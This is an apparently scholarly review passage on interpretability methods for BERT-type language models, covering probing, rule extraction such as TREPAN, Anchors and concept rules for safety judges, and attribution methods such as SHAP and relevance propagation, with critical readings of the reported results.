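Some probing studies use no trained classifier. To test coreference, Peters and colleagues took 904 sentences in which a pronoun refers to an earlier noun. They adjusted the pronoun's embedding to remove the influence of its own phrase, then chose whichever preceding noun matching it in number had the most similar embedding. This found the right noun in 52 to 57 percent of sentences at the best layers. Always choosing the first noun that matched in number succeeded in 47 percent, and a specialised coreference system in 64 percent. The method was not trained on coreference labels, so it avoids the usual worry that a probe has learned the task from its labels.

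Jumelet and Hupkes (2018), in *Do Language Models Understand Anything?*, probed an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads from left to right, and also tested its predictions. They studied negative polarity items, in particular "any" and related words such as "anything". "Bill did not buy any books" is correct, but "Bill did buy any books" is not, because "any" needs a context like the one "not" creates.

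The first test compared how well the model predicted sentences with and without the negation. Removing "not" made sentences less predictable in 92.7 percent of cases even when the calculation left out "any", so this comparison alone would have been misleading. Jumelet and Hupkes so also swapped "any" for "some". The model gave "any" a higher probability after a negation and "some" a higher probability without one. These differences shrank as the distance between the negation and "any" grew.

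For the second test, they trained a linear probe to label each word by its position relative to the scope of the negation, which is the part of the sentence where "any" is allowed. The probe labelled 89.7 percent of words correctly, compared with 72.5 percent for a baseline that added up GloVe vectors. The difference was larger for whole sentences. The probe labelled 56.8 percent of them without an error, compared with 22.1 percent for the baseline. The probe did worst on words after the end of the scope, labelling 75.2 percent of them correctly.

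Jumelet and Hupkes chose a linear probe because the LSTM's own output layer is linear and uses the same embeddings, so any information the probe can extract is also available to the output layer. This doesn't prove that the model uses the information, but together with the first test it makes a stronger case than a probe alone. Tenney and colleagues recommend the same combination in their study of BERT's layers, noting that finding a pattern "does not tell us how it is used".

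van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, come closer to explaining predictions than most studies in this family, because they follow BERT's representations on the way to an answer.

### From BERT to larger models

Waldis and colleagues reviewed 274 probing studies published between 2015 and August 2023, which together covered 289 tasks and 161 language models. The coverage was uneven. Researchers had tested BERT on 72 percent of the tasks, but they had tried the most popular task, part of speech, on only 23 percent of the models and had tested almost no recent large models. This made results from different studies hard to compare.

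Holmes, a benchmark by Waldis and colleagues, applies the same kind of probe to 59 models and 208 English datasets. The datasets fall into five groups: morphology (the structure of words), syntax, semantics, reasoning (including negation and speculation) and discourse (the structure of longer texts). They also check the probes themselves, partly with control tasks, which replace the linguistic labels with arbitrary ones.

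Holmes tests a much wider range of models than the BERT studies and confirms their main pattern, that probes find morphology and syntax more reliably than semantics, reasoning or discourse. Larger models tend to score higher, especially on morphology and syntax, although no model is best at everything. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests, improves scores on morphology and syntax but has mixed effects on the other three.

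Surprisingly, even generative models with 70 billion parameters represent words less stably than BERT-type models with 110 million. An earlier, smaller difference appeared in Tenney and colleagues' edge-probing tests, where the first GPT averaged 84.4 and the smaller BERT, also with 12 layers, averaged 86.3. A plausible cause is that generative models use only the context to the left of each word. That would limit what each word's embedding contains, but would not necessarily make the model worse at grammar when it writes.

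Holmes probes only the last layer of each model, which probably makes its scores too low. In the edge-probing tests, BERT and GPT gained between 1 and 3 points when the probe could use all layers instead of just the input and the last one. But GPT gained no more than BERT, so the choice of layer does not obviously explain why generative models do worse.

*Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models*, the 2025 review whose subject matches Category A, covers 160 papers from 2018 to October 2024, in many languages. It excludes studies that, like Holmes, examine only the last layer. It also excludes fine-tuned models and chat models, because further training could distort a test of what pre-training teaches. Holmes does include instruction-tuned models, but since it doesn't examine their inner layers, neither work shows where in a chat model, the kind most people now use,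 each linguistic property appears.

Probing requires access to a model's embeddings, so outsiders cannot probe a closed model. Asking such a model about grammar is a poor substitute, since Waldis and colleagues found that prompting for linguistic phenomena gave unreliable results.

### Properties outside linguistics

The procedure for probing part of speech can also be used with labels that are not linguistic. A researcher could collect statements such as "Fish live in water" and "Fish live in trees", label each one true or false, and train a probe on the embedding of the last token.

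If this family is defined by linguistic building blocks, as Binder and colleagues define category A, such a probe falls outside it, because truth is not one of those blocks. The two statements about fish have the same parts of speech and the same dependencies, but they differ in whether they are true, which no linguistic analysis of the sentences can determine. The 2025 review similarly distinguishes linguistic knowledge from encyclopaedic facts and common-sense reasoning.

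This distinction is hard to apply in practice. Edge probing includes labels for whether one thing caused another and whether a participant was aware of an event. Waldis and colleagues include sentiment among the abilities that Holmes covers, but Binder and colleagues treat sentiment terms as the predictions that need explaining. For the 2025 review, two people judged whether each candidate paper deals with linguistic knowledge inside a model, and their agreement was only moderate (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

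A strict reading would also put a probe for part of speech in category A but an identical probe for truth in category C, alongside attention scores and pictures of neurons. It makes more sense to define the family as methods that test what a model's embeddings contain, with linguistic building blocks as the best-studied case. However, this definition is less closely connected to Binder and colleagues' own method, because a property such as truth cannot serve as a condition in their rules.

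Truth probes need different baselines from part-of-speech probes, which have to separate the effect of context from what can be predicted from the word alone. A truth probe might learn which words tend to occur together in true statements, just as a bag-of-words baseline achieved most of ELMo's improvement on relations. To rule this out, a researcher could test the probe on pairs of statements that use the same words, such as "Paris is north of Rome" and "Rome is north of Paris".

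## Rule extraction from inputs and outputs

A restaurant might change its soup because BERT has marked "bland" and "cold" as sentiment terms. To check such a decision, an auditor has to know which texts lead to which labels. A set of readable rules that reproduces BERT's labels shows this directly, whereas probes show what the embeddings contain.

Unlike probing, pedagogical extraction also works on closed models. Anyone who doubts a rule can apply it to new texts and count how often its predictions match the model's outputs. As Binder and colleagues suggest, an auditor can also search the rules for conditions that should not be there, such as gender in a model that screens job applications.

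In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) judge people's understanding of a model by whether they can predict what it will do with inputs they have not seen. Rules suit this test because their conditions show where they apply. Ribeiro and colleagues add that users prefer rules to the alternatives and trust them more, and Binder and colleagues repeat the claim. The supporting studies date from 2007 and 2009, long before BERT.

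### Growing a decision tree from a network's answers

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes TREPAN, which shows the basic procedure in its simplest form. TREPAN produces a decision tree, a series of questions about the input in which each answer leads to another question or to a leaf with a label. Every path from the top of the tree to a leaf is an if-then rule.

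Programs that learn decision trees from data tend to run short of examples. Each question divides the examples into smaller groups, so the questions near the bottom depend on only a few. TREPAN avoids this problem because it can generate new inputs and use the network to label them:

1. Run the training examples through the network and replace their labels with the network's.
2. Start with a tree that has a single leaf.
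3. Choose the leaf where another question could improve fidelity most.
4. Generate more inputs that would reach this leaf and let the network label them, until there are at least 1,000 examples.
5. Add the question that best separates the network's labels.
6. Repeat from step 3 until each leaf almost certainly contains a single label or the tree reaches its size limit.

For step 3, TREPAN calculates a priority for every leaf n:

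priority(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity(n) is the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network agree. Suppose one leaf receives 40 percent of inputs and has a fidelity of 0.9, while another receives 10 percent and has a fidelity of 0.5. Their priorities are 0.04 and 0.05, so TREPAN expands the smaller leaf first.

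A question in the tree can combine several conditions, such as whether a patient meets at least two of three criteria (high blood pressure, chest pain and an age above 60). An ordinary tree would need several questions to express this.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems and limited each tree to 15 questions. They compared it with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data.

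| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

Fidelity here means agreement with the network. The extracted trees predicted the data better than the C4.5 trees on every problem, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees contained 10 questions on average, compared with 155 for C4.5's.

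These networks were tiny by current standards, with at most 40 hidden units and between 13 and 64 input features. TREPAN is also hard to apply to text because it creates new inputs by choosing each feature's value at random, according to how often that value occurs in the training data. It chooses each value independently of the others, apart from meeting the conditions on the path. This works tolerably for a patient's age and blood pressure, but words chosen this way would rarely form a sentence, and a model's labels for scrambled text are a poor guide to its labels for real reviews.

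### Anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues stay close to real text by starting from a single sentence and changing some of its words. Their example is "This movie is not bad.", which a recurrent network classifies as positive. The explanation is a rule called an anchor, here the words "not" and "bad". As long as these two words remain, the network almost always predicts "positive", even when the other words change.

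Let x be the original sentence, f(x) the model's prediction for it, and A a set of words from x. The precision of A is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the words in A stay and others change:

prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x)), where z is an altered sentence that keeps every word in A

The rule A is an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. Their program produces the altered sentences by replacing words that are not in A with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words of similar meaning. For example, "This movie is not bad" might become "This director is not bad".

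A rule that contains every word of the sentence always meets this condition, but it hardly applies to anything else. The program therefore looks for the anchor with the largest coverage:

cov(A) = P(z contains every word in A), where z is an altered sentence in which any word may change

Coverage in this sense concerns variations on one sentence. It is not the share of next week's reviews to which the rule will apply.

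A five-word sentence has 32 possible sets of words, and a 20-word sentence has more than a million, so the program can't test every set. It starts with an empty rule and adds one word at a time. Suppose the network predicts "positive" for 45 percent of the altered sentences that keep only "not", and for 15 percent of those that keep only "bad". Neither word alone is an anchor, so the program keeps the ten most precise rules and extends each by another word. If the figure is 97 percent for sentences that keep both "not" and "bad", the pair is an anchor.

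The program estimates these percentages from samples, and each sample requires another prediction from the model, so it concentrates its sampling on the rules that are hardest to rank. It accepts a rule only if there is enough statistical confidence, 95 percent in these experiments, that the rule's true precision is at least τ. Of the accepted rules, it returns the one with the largest coverage.

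Ribeiro and colleagues tell users that the network will predict "positive" with a probability of at least 0.95 whenever a sentence contains "not" and "bad". Their test supports a narrower claim, because every altered sentence had the same length as the original and kept "not" directly before "bad". The test included no sentence like "The soup was bad and I will not return", which also contains both words. In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) compared Anchors with LIME, a method that gives each word a weight, and found that an anchor need not contain the words that most influence a prediction.

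Ribeiro and colleagues also compared the two methods in a user study. The 26 participants, who had taken or were taking a machine learning course, predicted what models would output. They could answer "I don't know", and precision covers only the cases where they made a prediction. The table shows the results after one explanation.

| Task | Precision with LIME | Precision with an anchor | Cases answered with LIME | Cases answered with an anchor |
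|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Re-arrest after prison | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| Questions about a first image | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
| Questions about a second image | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

Anchors helped participants recognise which cases they could predict, which were fewer than half of the total. Adding a second explanation put LIME ahead on the income task, with 89.9 percent precision compared with 87.4 percent for anchors. The study did not include the sentiment model, so it provides only indirect evidence about explanations of reviews.

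Several anchors can also form a partial global explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a procedure that selects a small set of anchors to cover as many cases as possible. On tabular data, ten anchors covered about half of the cases. The rest had no explanation, but users could see which cases these were.

### Anchors for fake news

Szczepański, Pawlicki and colleagues (2021), in *New explainability method for BERT-based model in fake news detection*, applied Anchors and LIME to DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT. They kept DistilBERT's parameters fixed and trained additional layers to classify news titles as real or fake. Their data contained 21,417 real titles from Reuters and 23,481 fake ones, and the detector classified 98 percent of the test titles correctly. They show the anchors for four titles:

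| Title | Correct class | Detector's label | Anchor | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "FBI NEW YORK FIELD OFFICE Just Gave A Wake Up Call To Hillary Clinton" | fake | fake | none found | – |
| "Turkey-backed rebels in Syria put IS jihadists through rehab" | real | real | "rehab", "Turkey", "through" | 1.00 |
| "Trump looms behind both Obama and Haley speeches" | real | fake | "and", "Obama" | 0.96 |
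| "Pope Francis Demands Christians Apologize For Marginalizing LGBT People" | fake | real | "Pope", "Francis", "Demands", "Christians", "Apologize", "For" and a blank space | 1.00 |

The third anchor is the most useful. It suggests that the name "Obama" contributed to a false alarm, perhaps because many fake titles in the training data were about him. LIME also gave "and" and "Obama" the largest weights in this title. Szczepański and colleagues suspect that "rehab" and "through" in the second anchor are accidents of the search. The fourth anchor includes nearly the whole title, so it would rarely apply to another one.

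The program very often found no anchor for titles that the detector labelled as fake. A platform would most need a justification in these cases, because it might remove the post. The failure is surprising because a rule containing every word of the title should always qualify, so the cause may be the software or its settings. Szczepański and colleagues kept only three candidate rules at each step, compared with ten in the original experiments.

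They also replaced words with a placeholder for unknown words. A precision of 0.96 therefore describes how the detector treats titles with gaps. A test with plausible substitute words would give stronger evidence about real titles.

### Do these rules use only the previous word?

Binder and colleagues object that the rules in both papers use no context beyond the previous word and refer to specific words. The claim about context is mostly wrong. In *Anchors*, only the examples for a part-of-speech tagger have conditions on the previous word. One rule for "I went to a play yesterday" is that "play" is a noun if the previous word is a determiner, such as "a". This condition names a part of speech, so the objection about specific words doesn't apply to it.

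Other anchors combine words from anywhere in a sentence. An anchor for a system that translates English into Portuguese contains "This", "is" and "question" from "This is the question we must address". The system has to translate "This" as either the feminine "esta" or the masculine "este", and the Portuguese word for "question" is feminine. Szczepański and colleagues' anchor for the title about Turkey connects the first word with the last.

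Binder and colleagues are right that these rules contain no grammatical relations. An anchor can require both "fish" and "good", but it can't require "fish" to be the subject of "good". Their criticism about specific words also applies to the sentiment and fake-news anchors. Each anchor also still comes from a single prediction.

### Global rules for BERT

Ribeiro and colleagues rejected global surrogates. They argued that a simple model cannot fully capture a complex one, and that users draw false conclusions because they can't tell where the two agree. Binder and colleagues accept a loss of fidelity, which they measure in their experiments, in exchange for a single set of rules that an auditor can check in advance.

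Fine-tuned versions of BERT labeled every token in 150,000 sentences of restaurant reviews (2.3 million tokens) and 150,000 sentences of laptop reviews (2.6 million tokens). Of these sentences, 65 percent were used to generate rules, 15 percent to select them and 20 percent to test the result.

Each rule joins its conditions with "and", using at most two conditions on single tokens and at most one relation between two tokens. A rule of length one concerns one token, and a rule of length two connects two tokens. Binder and colleagues tried both lengths with specific words and with linguistic categories, which gives four setups.

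Rule generation collects every rule that occurs at least ten times in the training sentences, so that no rule fits only a handful of cases. Rule selection then starts with an empty set and adds a rule whenever doing so improves the set's F1 score on the validation sentences. If two rules in the final set give a token different labels, the token gets the label from the more precise rule.

Suppose BERT labels 100 tokens in the validation sentences as sentiment terms:

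- Rule 1 labels 50 tokens, and BERT agrees on 45. F1 is 2 × 45 / (50 + 100) = 0.60.
- Rule 2 labels another 30, and BERT agrees on 20. F1 rises to 2 × 65 / (80 + 100) = 0.72, so the rule stays.
- Rule 3 labels another 40, and BERT agrees on 12. F1 would fall to 2 × 77 / (120 + 100) = 0.70, so the program rejects it.

A new rule raises F1 whenever BERT agrees with a fraction of its added labels greater than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.70, a rule improves the score even if BERT disagrees with 60 percent of the labels it adds. The procedure also has no penalty for the number of rules, so a rule that improves F1 by a tiny amount still enters the set. Both properties help explain the results below.

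The selected rule that covers "friendly" in "John is friendly and welcoming" has three conditions:

IF token 1 is a proper noun AND token 2 is an adjective AND token 1 is the nominal subject of token 2, THEN token 2 is a sentiment term.

In "The Homeburger was huge.", the proper noun "Homeburger" is the subject of the adjective "huge", so the rule labels "huge" as a sentiment term, as BERT does. The rule doesn't apply to "The fish was good!" because "fish" is a common noun.

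The rule agrees with BERT on 89 percent of the tokens it labels and recovers about 350 sentiment terms in the restaurant reviews, less than 1 percent of those BERT found. Another rule labels a word as a sentiment term if it belongs to a synset of "good" and modifies a noun. It has a precision of 99 percent and recovers more than 1,000 terms. So even accurate rules with general conditions cover little on their own.

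The next table shows the fidelity (F1) of each setup on the test sentences, with the number of rules in brackets.

| Setup | Restaurants, aspect terms | Laptops, aspect terms | Restaurants, sentiment terms | Laptops, sentiment terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, length one | 75.0% (1,169) | 78.0% (944) | 76.8% (757) | 75.0% (700) |
| Words, up to length two | 78.2% (9,770) | 82.4% (9,004) | 81.7% (5,627) | 79.1% (5,491) |
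| Linguistic categories, length one | 58.4% (27) | 53.4% (35) | 65.9% (15) | 57.8% (21) |
| Linguistic categories, up to length two | 66.0% (2,791) | 62.8% (2,718) | 69.9% (1,787) | 65.7% (1,973) |

Rules about the category of a single token are short and few, but they label too many tokens. For aspect terms in restaurant reviews, the 27 rules recover 86 percent of BERT's labels, but only 44 percent of the labels they assign match BERT's. This would happen if the rules labelled most nouns as aspect terms, since reviewers also use nouns for other things.

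Binder and colleagues recommend linguistic categories up to length two for users who value fidelity and comprehensibility equally. They base this on the number of distinct values in the conditions, which is at most 298. But this setup needs between 1,787 and 2,791 rules, and few people could read that many. For sentiment terms in restaurant reviews, increasing the length from one to two raises F1 by 4 points and the number of rules from 15 to 1,787.

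A plain list of words looks like the better compromise. It has higher fidelity than the recommended setup on both tasks in both domains, and it uses fewer than half as many rules. Each rule is easier to read because it contains only one word. The recommended setup is better only in the number of distinct values, and perhaps for words that were not in the training sentences.

Binder and colleagues stress that rules need relations between words because BERT uses context. Yet adding relations to the word-based rules improved F1 by only 3 to 5 points, so for these two tasks, most of what the rules can reproduce depends on the word alone. BERT may still use context in ways that short rules cannot express, and the remaining errors may be exactly those cases.

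Binder and colleagues searched their rules for signs of discrimination, such as synsets that refer to gender or origin, and found none. But this audit could easily overlook biased treatment of a small group, because the category rules of up to length two miss between 21 and 34 percent of BERT's labels, and rule generation drops any pattern that occurs fewer than ten times.

Binder and colleagues want to prevent a model from assigning negative sentiment to certain countries or genders. But in their experiments, BERT decides only whether a word expresses an opinion, not whether the opinion is negative, so no rule about these labels could reveal that kind of bias. A more direct test would plant a known behaviour in a model and check whether the rules reveal it, which is the subject of *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025).

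### From grammatical categories to concepts

Parts of speech and dependencies can help explain why a model labels a word. They are less helpful when a model classifies a whole text, as many language models now do. For example, a company may use a model to decide whether a user's request is harmful. "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" has much the same grammar as a question about building a real weapon, but the model should classify the two differently because Minecraft is a video game.

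Agiollo and colleagues published GELPE, a global method for language models, in 2024. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) describes how GELPE identifies the words that matter for individual predictions and then learns a decision tree from them. Its conditions are therefore words, as in Binder and colleagues' rules, but its predictions are about whole texts. Earlier applications include spam detection and sorting texts by topic.

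Gajcin and colleagues replace words with concepts, such as "video game context". In their method, CLoVE explains single decisions, and GloVE (unrelated to the GloVe word vectors) combines these explanations into global rules. They applied the method to IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard, two models that classify requests as harmful or harmless.

One request in their paper is "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?", which the judge model wrongly classifies as harmful. CLoVE explains the decision in three steps:

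1. A second language model suggests concepts that would support each possible label, such as "distressing imagery" for harmful and "culinary context" for harmless.
2. LIME identifies the words that count towards each label. "Cut off" counts towards harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" count towards harmless.
3. Another call to a language model checks which concepts these words support, and CLoVE discards the rest.

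According to the result, the judge labels the request harmful because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry". A developer could conclude that the judge's definition of harm needs an exception for cooking.

GloVE collects the concepts from many such explanations and groups similar ones. For each group, a language model suggests several labels. A program called FactReasoner estimates which label follows from the most concepts in the group, and that label replaces those concepts. After several rounds, GloVE produces rules of the form "harmful if concept A, despite concept B or C". Such a rule applies when a request contains A and at least one of B and C.

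This is still pedagogical extraction, because GloVE uses only the judge's inputs and outputs. The rules are easier to relate to a company's policy than rules about nouns, but deciding whether a request contains "distressing imagery" takes judgement, unlike checking whether it contains a particular word. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that the language models they use to suggest and label concepts can introduce their own biases, and nobody has explained those models.

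They measured fidelity on seven collections of requests and other texts, using accuracy (the share of decisions on which the rules and the judge agree) and F1. Each cell of the table gives GloVE's score first and GELPE's second.

| Dataset | Granite Guardian, accuracy | Granite Guardian, F1 | Llama Guard, accuracy | Llama Guard, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 / 0.61 | 0.93 / 0.75 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.98 |
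| BeaverTails | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.16 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 / 0.34 | 1.00 / 0.15 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.69 | 0.57 / 0.68 | 0.67 / 0.28 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 / 0.56 | 0.87 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.61 | 0.73 / 0.75 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 / 0.22 | 0.99 / 0.35 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.66 / 0.08 |

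For Granite Guardian, GloVE does better on every dataset except BeaverTails, where the two methods tie. For Llama Guard, GELPE has higher accuracy on five of the seven datasets: AgentHarm, HarmBench, OpenAIMod, SimpleSafetyTests and XSTest. It also has higher F1 on AgentHarm, HarmBench and SafeRLHF. Gajcin and colleagues mention GELPE's higher accuracy only on OpenAIMod and XSTest, and describe the results on AgentHarm, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, where the differences are small, as comparable.

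GELPE's advantage on OpenAIMod and XSTest means little. Its F1 on XSTest is 0.08, which suggests that its tree hardly ever identifies the requests that Llama Guard labels harmful and gets its accuracy from the harmless ones. High scores on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests can be just as uninformative. Both consist of harmful requests, so a single rule that labels everything harmful would also match a good judge's labels almost every time.

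Some of the figures are also doubtful. Gajcin and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.99 for GloVE on SimpleSafetyTests, but F1 cannot be higher than about 0.97 at that accuracy. On OpenAIMod, GloVE's accuracy for Granite Guardian is 0.83 in the main comparison and 0.74 in a later experiment that tests the effect of removing FactReasoner. If this is normal variation between runs, many of the smaller differences in the table are not meaningful.

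Gajcin and colleagues then tested the effect of changing the wording, and they count the rules' greater stability compared with the judges as a strength of GloVE. When they surrounded OpenAIMod texts with unrelated content, Granite Guardian's accuracy against the true labels fell by 29 percentage points, while the rules' accuracy rose by 4. For an auditor this is a drawback, because the rules fail to reproduce a serious weakness of the judge. The rules and the judge were about equally accurate on the original texts, so they must disagree on roughly a third of the altered ones, compared with 17 percent of the originals.

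In a user study, 18 employees of the researchers' organisation saw either GloVE's or GELPE's explanations and predicted how a judge would classify ten requests from XSTest. They were right 60 percent of the time with GloVE and 58 percent with GELPE, a difference that was not statistically significant. GloVE received higher satisfaction ratings, but only the difference in perceived usefulness was significant. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and the study had no control group without explanations, so it can't show whether either method helped.

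Gajcin and colleagues conclude that participants found the rules hard to understand despite their high fidelity. On XSTest, however, fidelity was not high, since a person who applied GloVE's rules perfectly would have predicted 74 percent of Granite Guardian's decisions and 60 percent of Llama Guard's. The participants' low scores may therefore be due as much to errors in the rules as to difficulty understanding them.

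## Other techniques: attribution, attention, visualisation and later additions

Before Gajcin and colleagues build rules from concepts, they use LIME to score the words of each request. Such scores, known as attributions, also serve as explanations on their own. If a model classifies "The fish was good!" as positive, an attribution might give "good" a score of 0.8, "fish" 0.1 and the other tokens about zero.

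Most of the works in category C produce attributions. An attribution shows which words mattered in a particular review, but it doesn't give the reader a condition to apply to the next one.

### Shapley values

The simplest way to score a word is to remove it and measure how the model's output changes. The result depends on the other words: "good" usually makes a review more positive, but after "not" it can do the opposite. The Shapley value therefore averages the word's effect over all combinations of the other words. In game theory, where the idea comes from, players join a team one at a time, and each receives the average of what they add over all possible joining orders. In machine learning, the input features take the role of the players (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023, *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*).

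For a text of n words, the Shapley value of word i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S of words that do not include i

Here v(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are present, so the second bracket is how much adding word i changes that output. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of adding words in which exactly the words in S come before i.

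Suppose a sentiment model produces these invented scores for parts of "not good", where a positive number means a favourable review:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "good" | +3 |
| "not good" | −2 |

Two words have two possible orders, each with a weight of ½. If "good" comes first, it adds 3. If it comes after "not", it changes the score from −1 to −2, adding −1. Its Shapley value is (3 − 1) / 2 = +1. "Not" adds −1 if it comes first and −5 if it comes after "good", so its value is −3. The two values sum to −2, the score of the full text.

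These two numbers don't show whether the words interact. Suppose that in another model "not" alone scores −3, "good" alone scores +1 and the pair scores −2. The Shapley values are also −3 and +1, but in this model neither word changes the effect of the other. Jumelet and Zuidema criticise attribution methods because a large score may come from the word itself or from its interaction with its neighbours, and the score doesn't show which.

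Calculating the values exactly is also impractical because, as in the search for anchors, there are too many sets of words to try them all. Programs therefore estimate the values from a sample. The best-known such program is SHAP, and *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods* (Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues, 2022) is a review devoted to its variants for text.

It is also not obvious what it means for a word to be absent. A program can replace the word with a neutral placeholder, but the model may behave erratically on text unlike anything in its training data. The program can instead insert other words, drawn either to fit the remaining words or independently of them. Jumelet and Zuidema report arguments for both. Words that fit keep the text realistic, but removing a feature should arguably break its connection with the others, which independent draws do. Each choice changes v(S), and so can change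 the Shapley values. In *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) still list the choice of baseline and the amount of computation required as the main limitations of SHAP for language models.

*BERT meets Shapley* (Kokalj, Škrlj and colleagues, 2021) adapts SHAP to BERT. SHAP takes a table of numbers as input, whereas BERT splits unusual words into fragments that have no clear meaning on their own. The paper's program, TransSHAP, assigns a number to each word in a text. SHAP varies the list of numbers, and TransSHAP turns each altered list back into text for BERT to classify, so the scores apply to whole words rather than fragments.

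They demonstrated TransSHAP on a BERT model they had trained to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral, with 66.6 percent accuracy. The output for a tweet is a bar chart with the words in their original order. In their example, which the model classified as negative, "hate" contributed strongly to the label and "lol" counted slightly against it.

Kokalj and colleagues showed 38 people, mostly researchers and doctoral students, the charts that LIME, SHAP and TransSHAP produce for the same example. TransSHAP's layout was rated highest, at 3.66 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for LIME and 2.42 for SHAP. But LIME came first in the overall ranking with 54.3 percent of the votes, ahead of TransSHAP with 40.0 percent. The survey compared only how the charts present each method's scores, so it provides no evidence about whether those scores are right. Kokalj and colleagues acknowledge that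 TransSHAP fills gaps with random words, which may produce ungrammatical or meaningless text.

### Gradients and relevance propagation

SHAP needs many predictions to explain a single one. Someone with access to a model's internals can instead use its gradients, which show how much the output would change if a number in an embedding changed slightly. A saliency map is a set of scores calculated from gradients, usually shown as colours over the words.

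Malkiel, Ginzburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting BERT-based Text Similarity via Activation and Saliency Maps*, use gradients to explain why a BERT model judges two texts to be similar. Their method, BTI, has four steps:

1. Run both texts through BERT, average each text's final embeddings, and calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages.
2. Multiply each number in a token's input embedding by its gradient, set negative products to zero, and add up the rest to get the token's saliency.
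3. Match each word with the word in the other text that has the most similar final embedding.
4. Score each pair by multiplying the two words' saliencies and their similarity, then keep the pairs in the highest-scoring groups.

For "The fish was good!" and "The salmon tasted great!", BTI might output the pairs "fish" and "salmon", and "good" and "great". If "fish" had a saliency of 0.9 and "salmon" 0.8, and their similarity was 0.95, the pair would score about 0.68. Because step 2 discards negative products, BTI can't show which words made the texts less similar.

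Malkiel and colleagues tested BTI on descriptions of clothes and on wine reviews. They checked that its output changes when random numbers replace BERT's parameters, since an explanation that stays the same cannot depend on what the model has learned. Several older saliency methods fail this check. Malkiel and colleagues also report that BTI's word pairs matched human judgement better than the alternatives, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

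Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show why gradients are unreliable in transformers, and correct the problem using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the model's output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats the process down to the input tokens. The conservation rule requires that no relevance appears or disappears on the way. If a layer has inputs xᵢ and outputs yⱼ, and R is relevance:

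Σ R(xᵢ) = Σ R(yⱼ)

If every layer follows this rule, the scores of the input tokens sum to the model's output. Suppose an attention head computes 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2, where 0.75 and 0.25 are the attention weights of two tokens, and the result has a relevance of 4. The first token supplied 1.5 of the 2, so it receives a relevance of 3, and the second receives 1.

Multiplying each input by its gradient satisfies the rule in some networks, but two components of a transformer, the attention head and layer normalisation, break it. An attention head's weights depend on the tokens, so changing a token alters both what the head mixes and in what proportions. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers in an embedding to a standard spread. Doubling all of its inputs leaves its outputs almost unchanged, so the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The share of relevance that remains is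 1 − Var / (ε + Var), where Var is the variance of the inputs and ε is a tiny constant. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about 0.001 percent remains.

Ali and colleagues solve this by treating the attention weights and the rescaling factor as constants while calculating the explanation. The remaining calculation is linear, so a program can divide relevance in proportion, as in the example above. The method gives each token in a sentence a positive or negative score.

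They tested the scores by replacing every token with a marker for unknown words, then restoring the tokens from most to least relevant. If the scores are good, the probability of the correct label should rise quickly. The table shows the area under this probability curve for two collections of film reviews. A larger area is better.

| Method | IMDB | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 |
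| Attention weights, last layer | 0.708 | 0.712 |
| Attention weights, combined across layers | 0.738 | 0.713 |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 0.872 | 0.821 |
| Input × gradient | 0.920 | 0.847 |
| Relevance propagation with both corrections | 0.939 | 0.908 |

Most of the improvement on SST-2 came from correcting layer normalisation, and that correction alone gave a score of 0.907. As with Szczepański and colleagues' anchors, the test relies on texts full of gaps, so it doesn't show how the model treats natural sentences.

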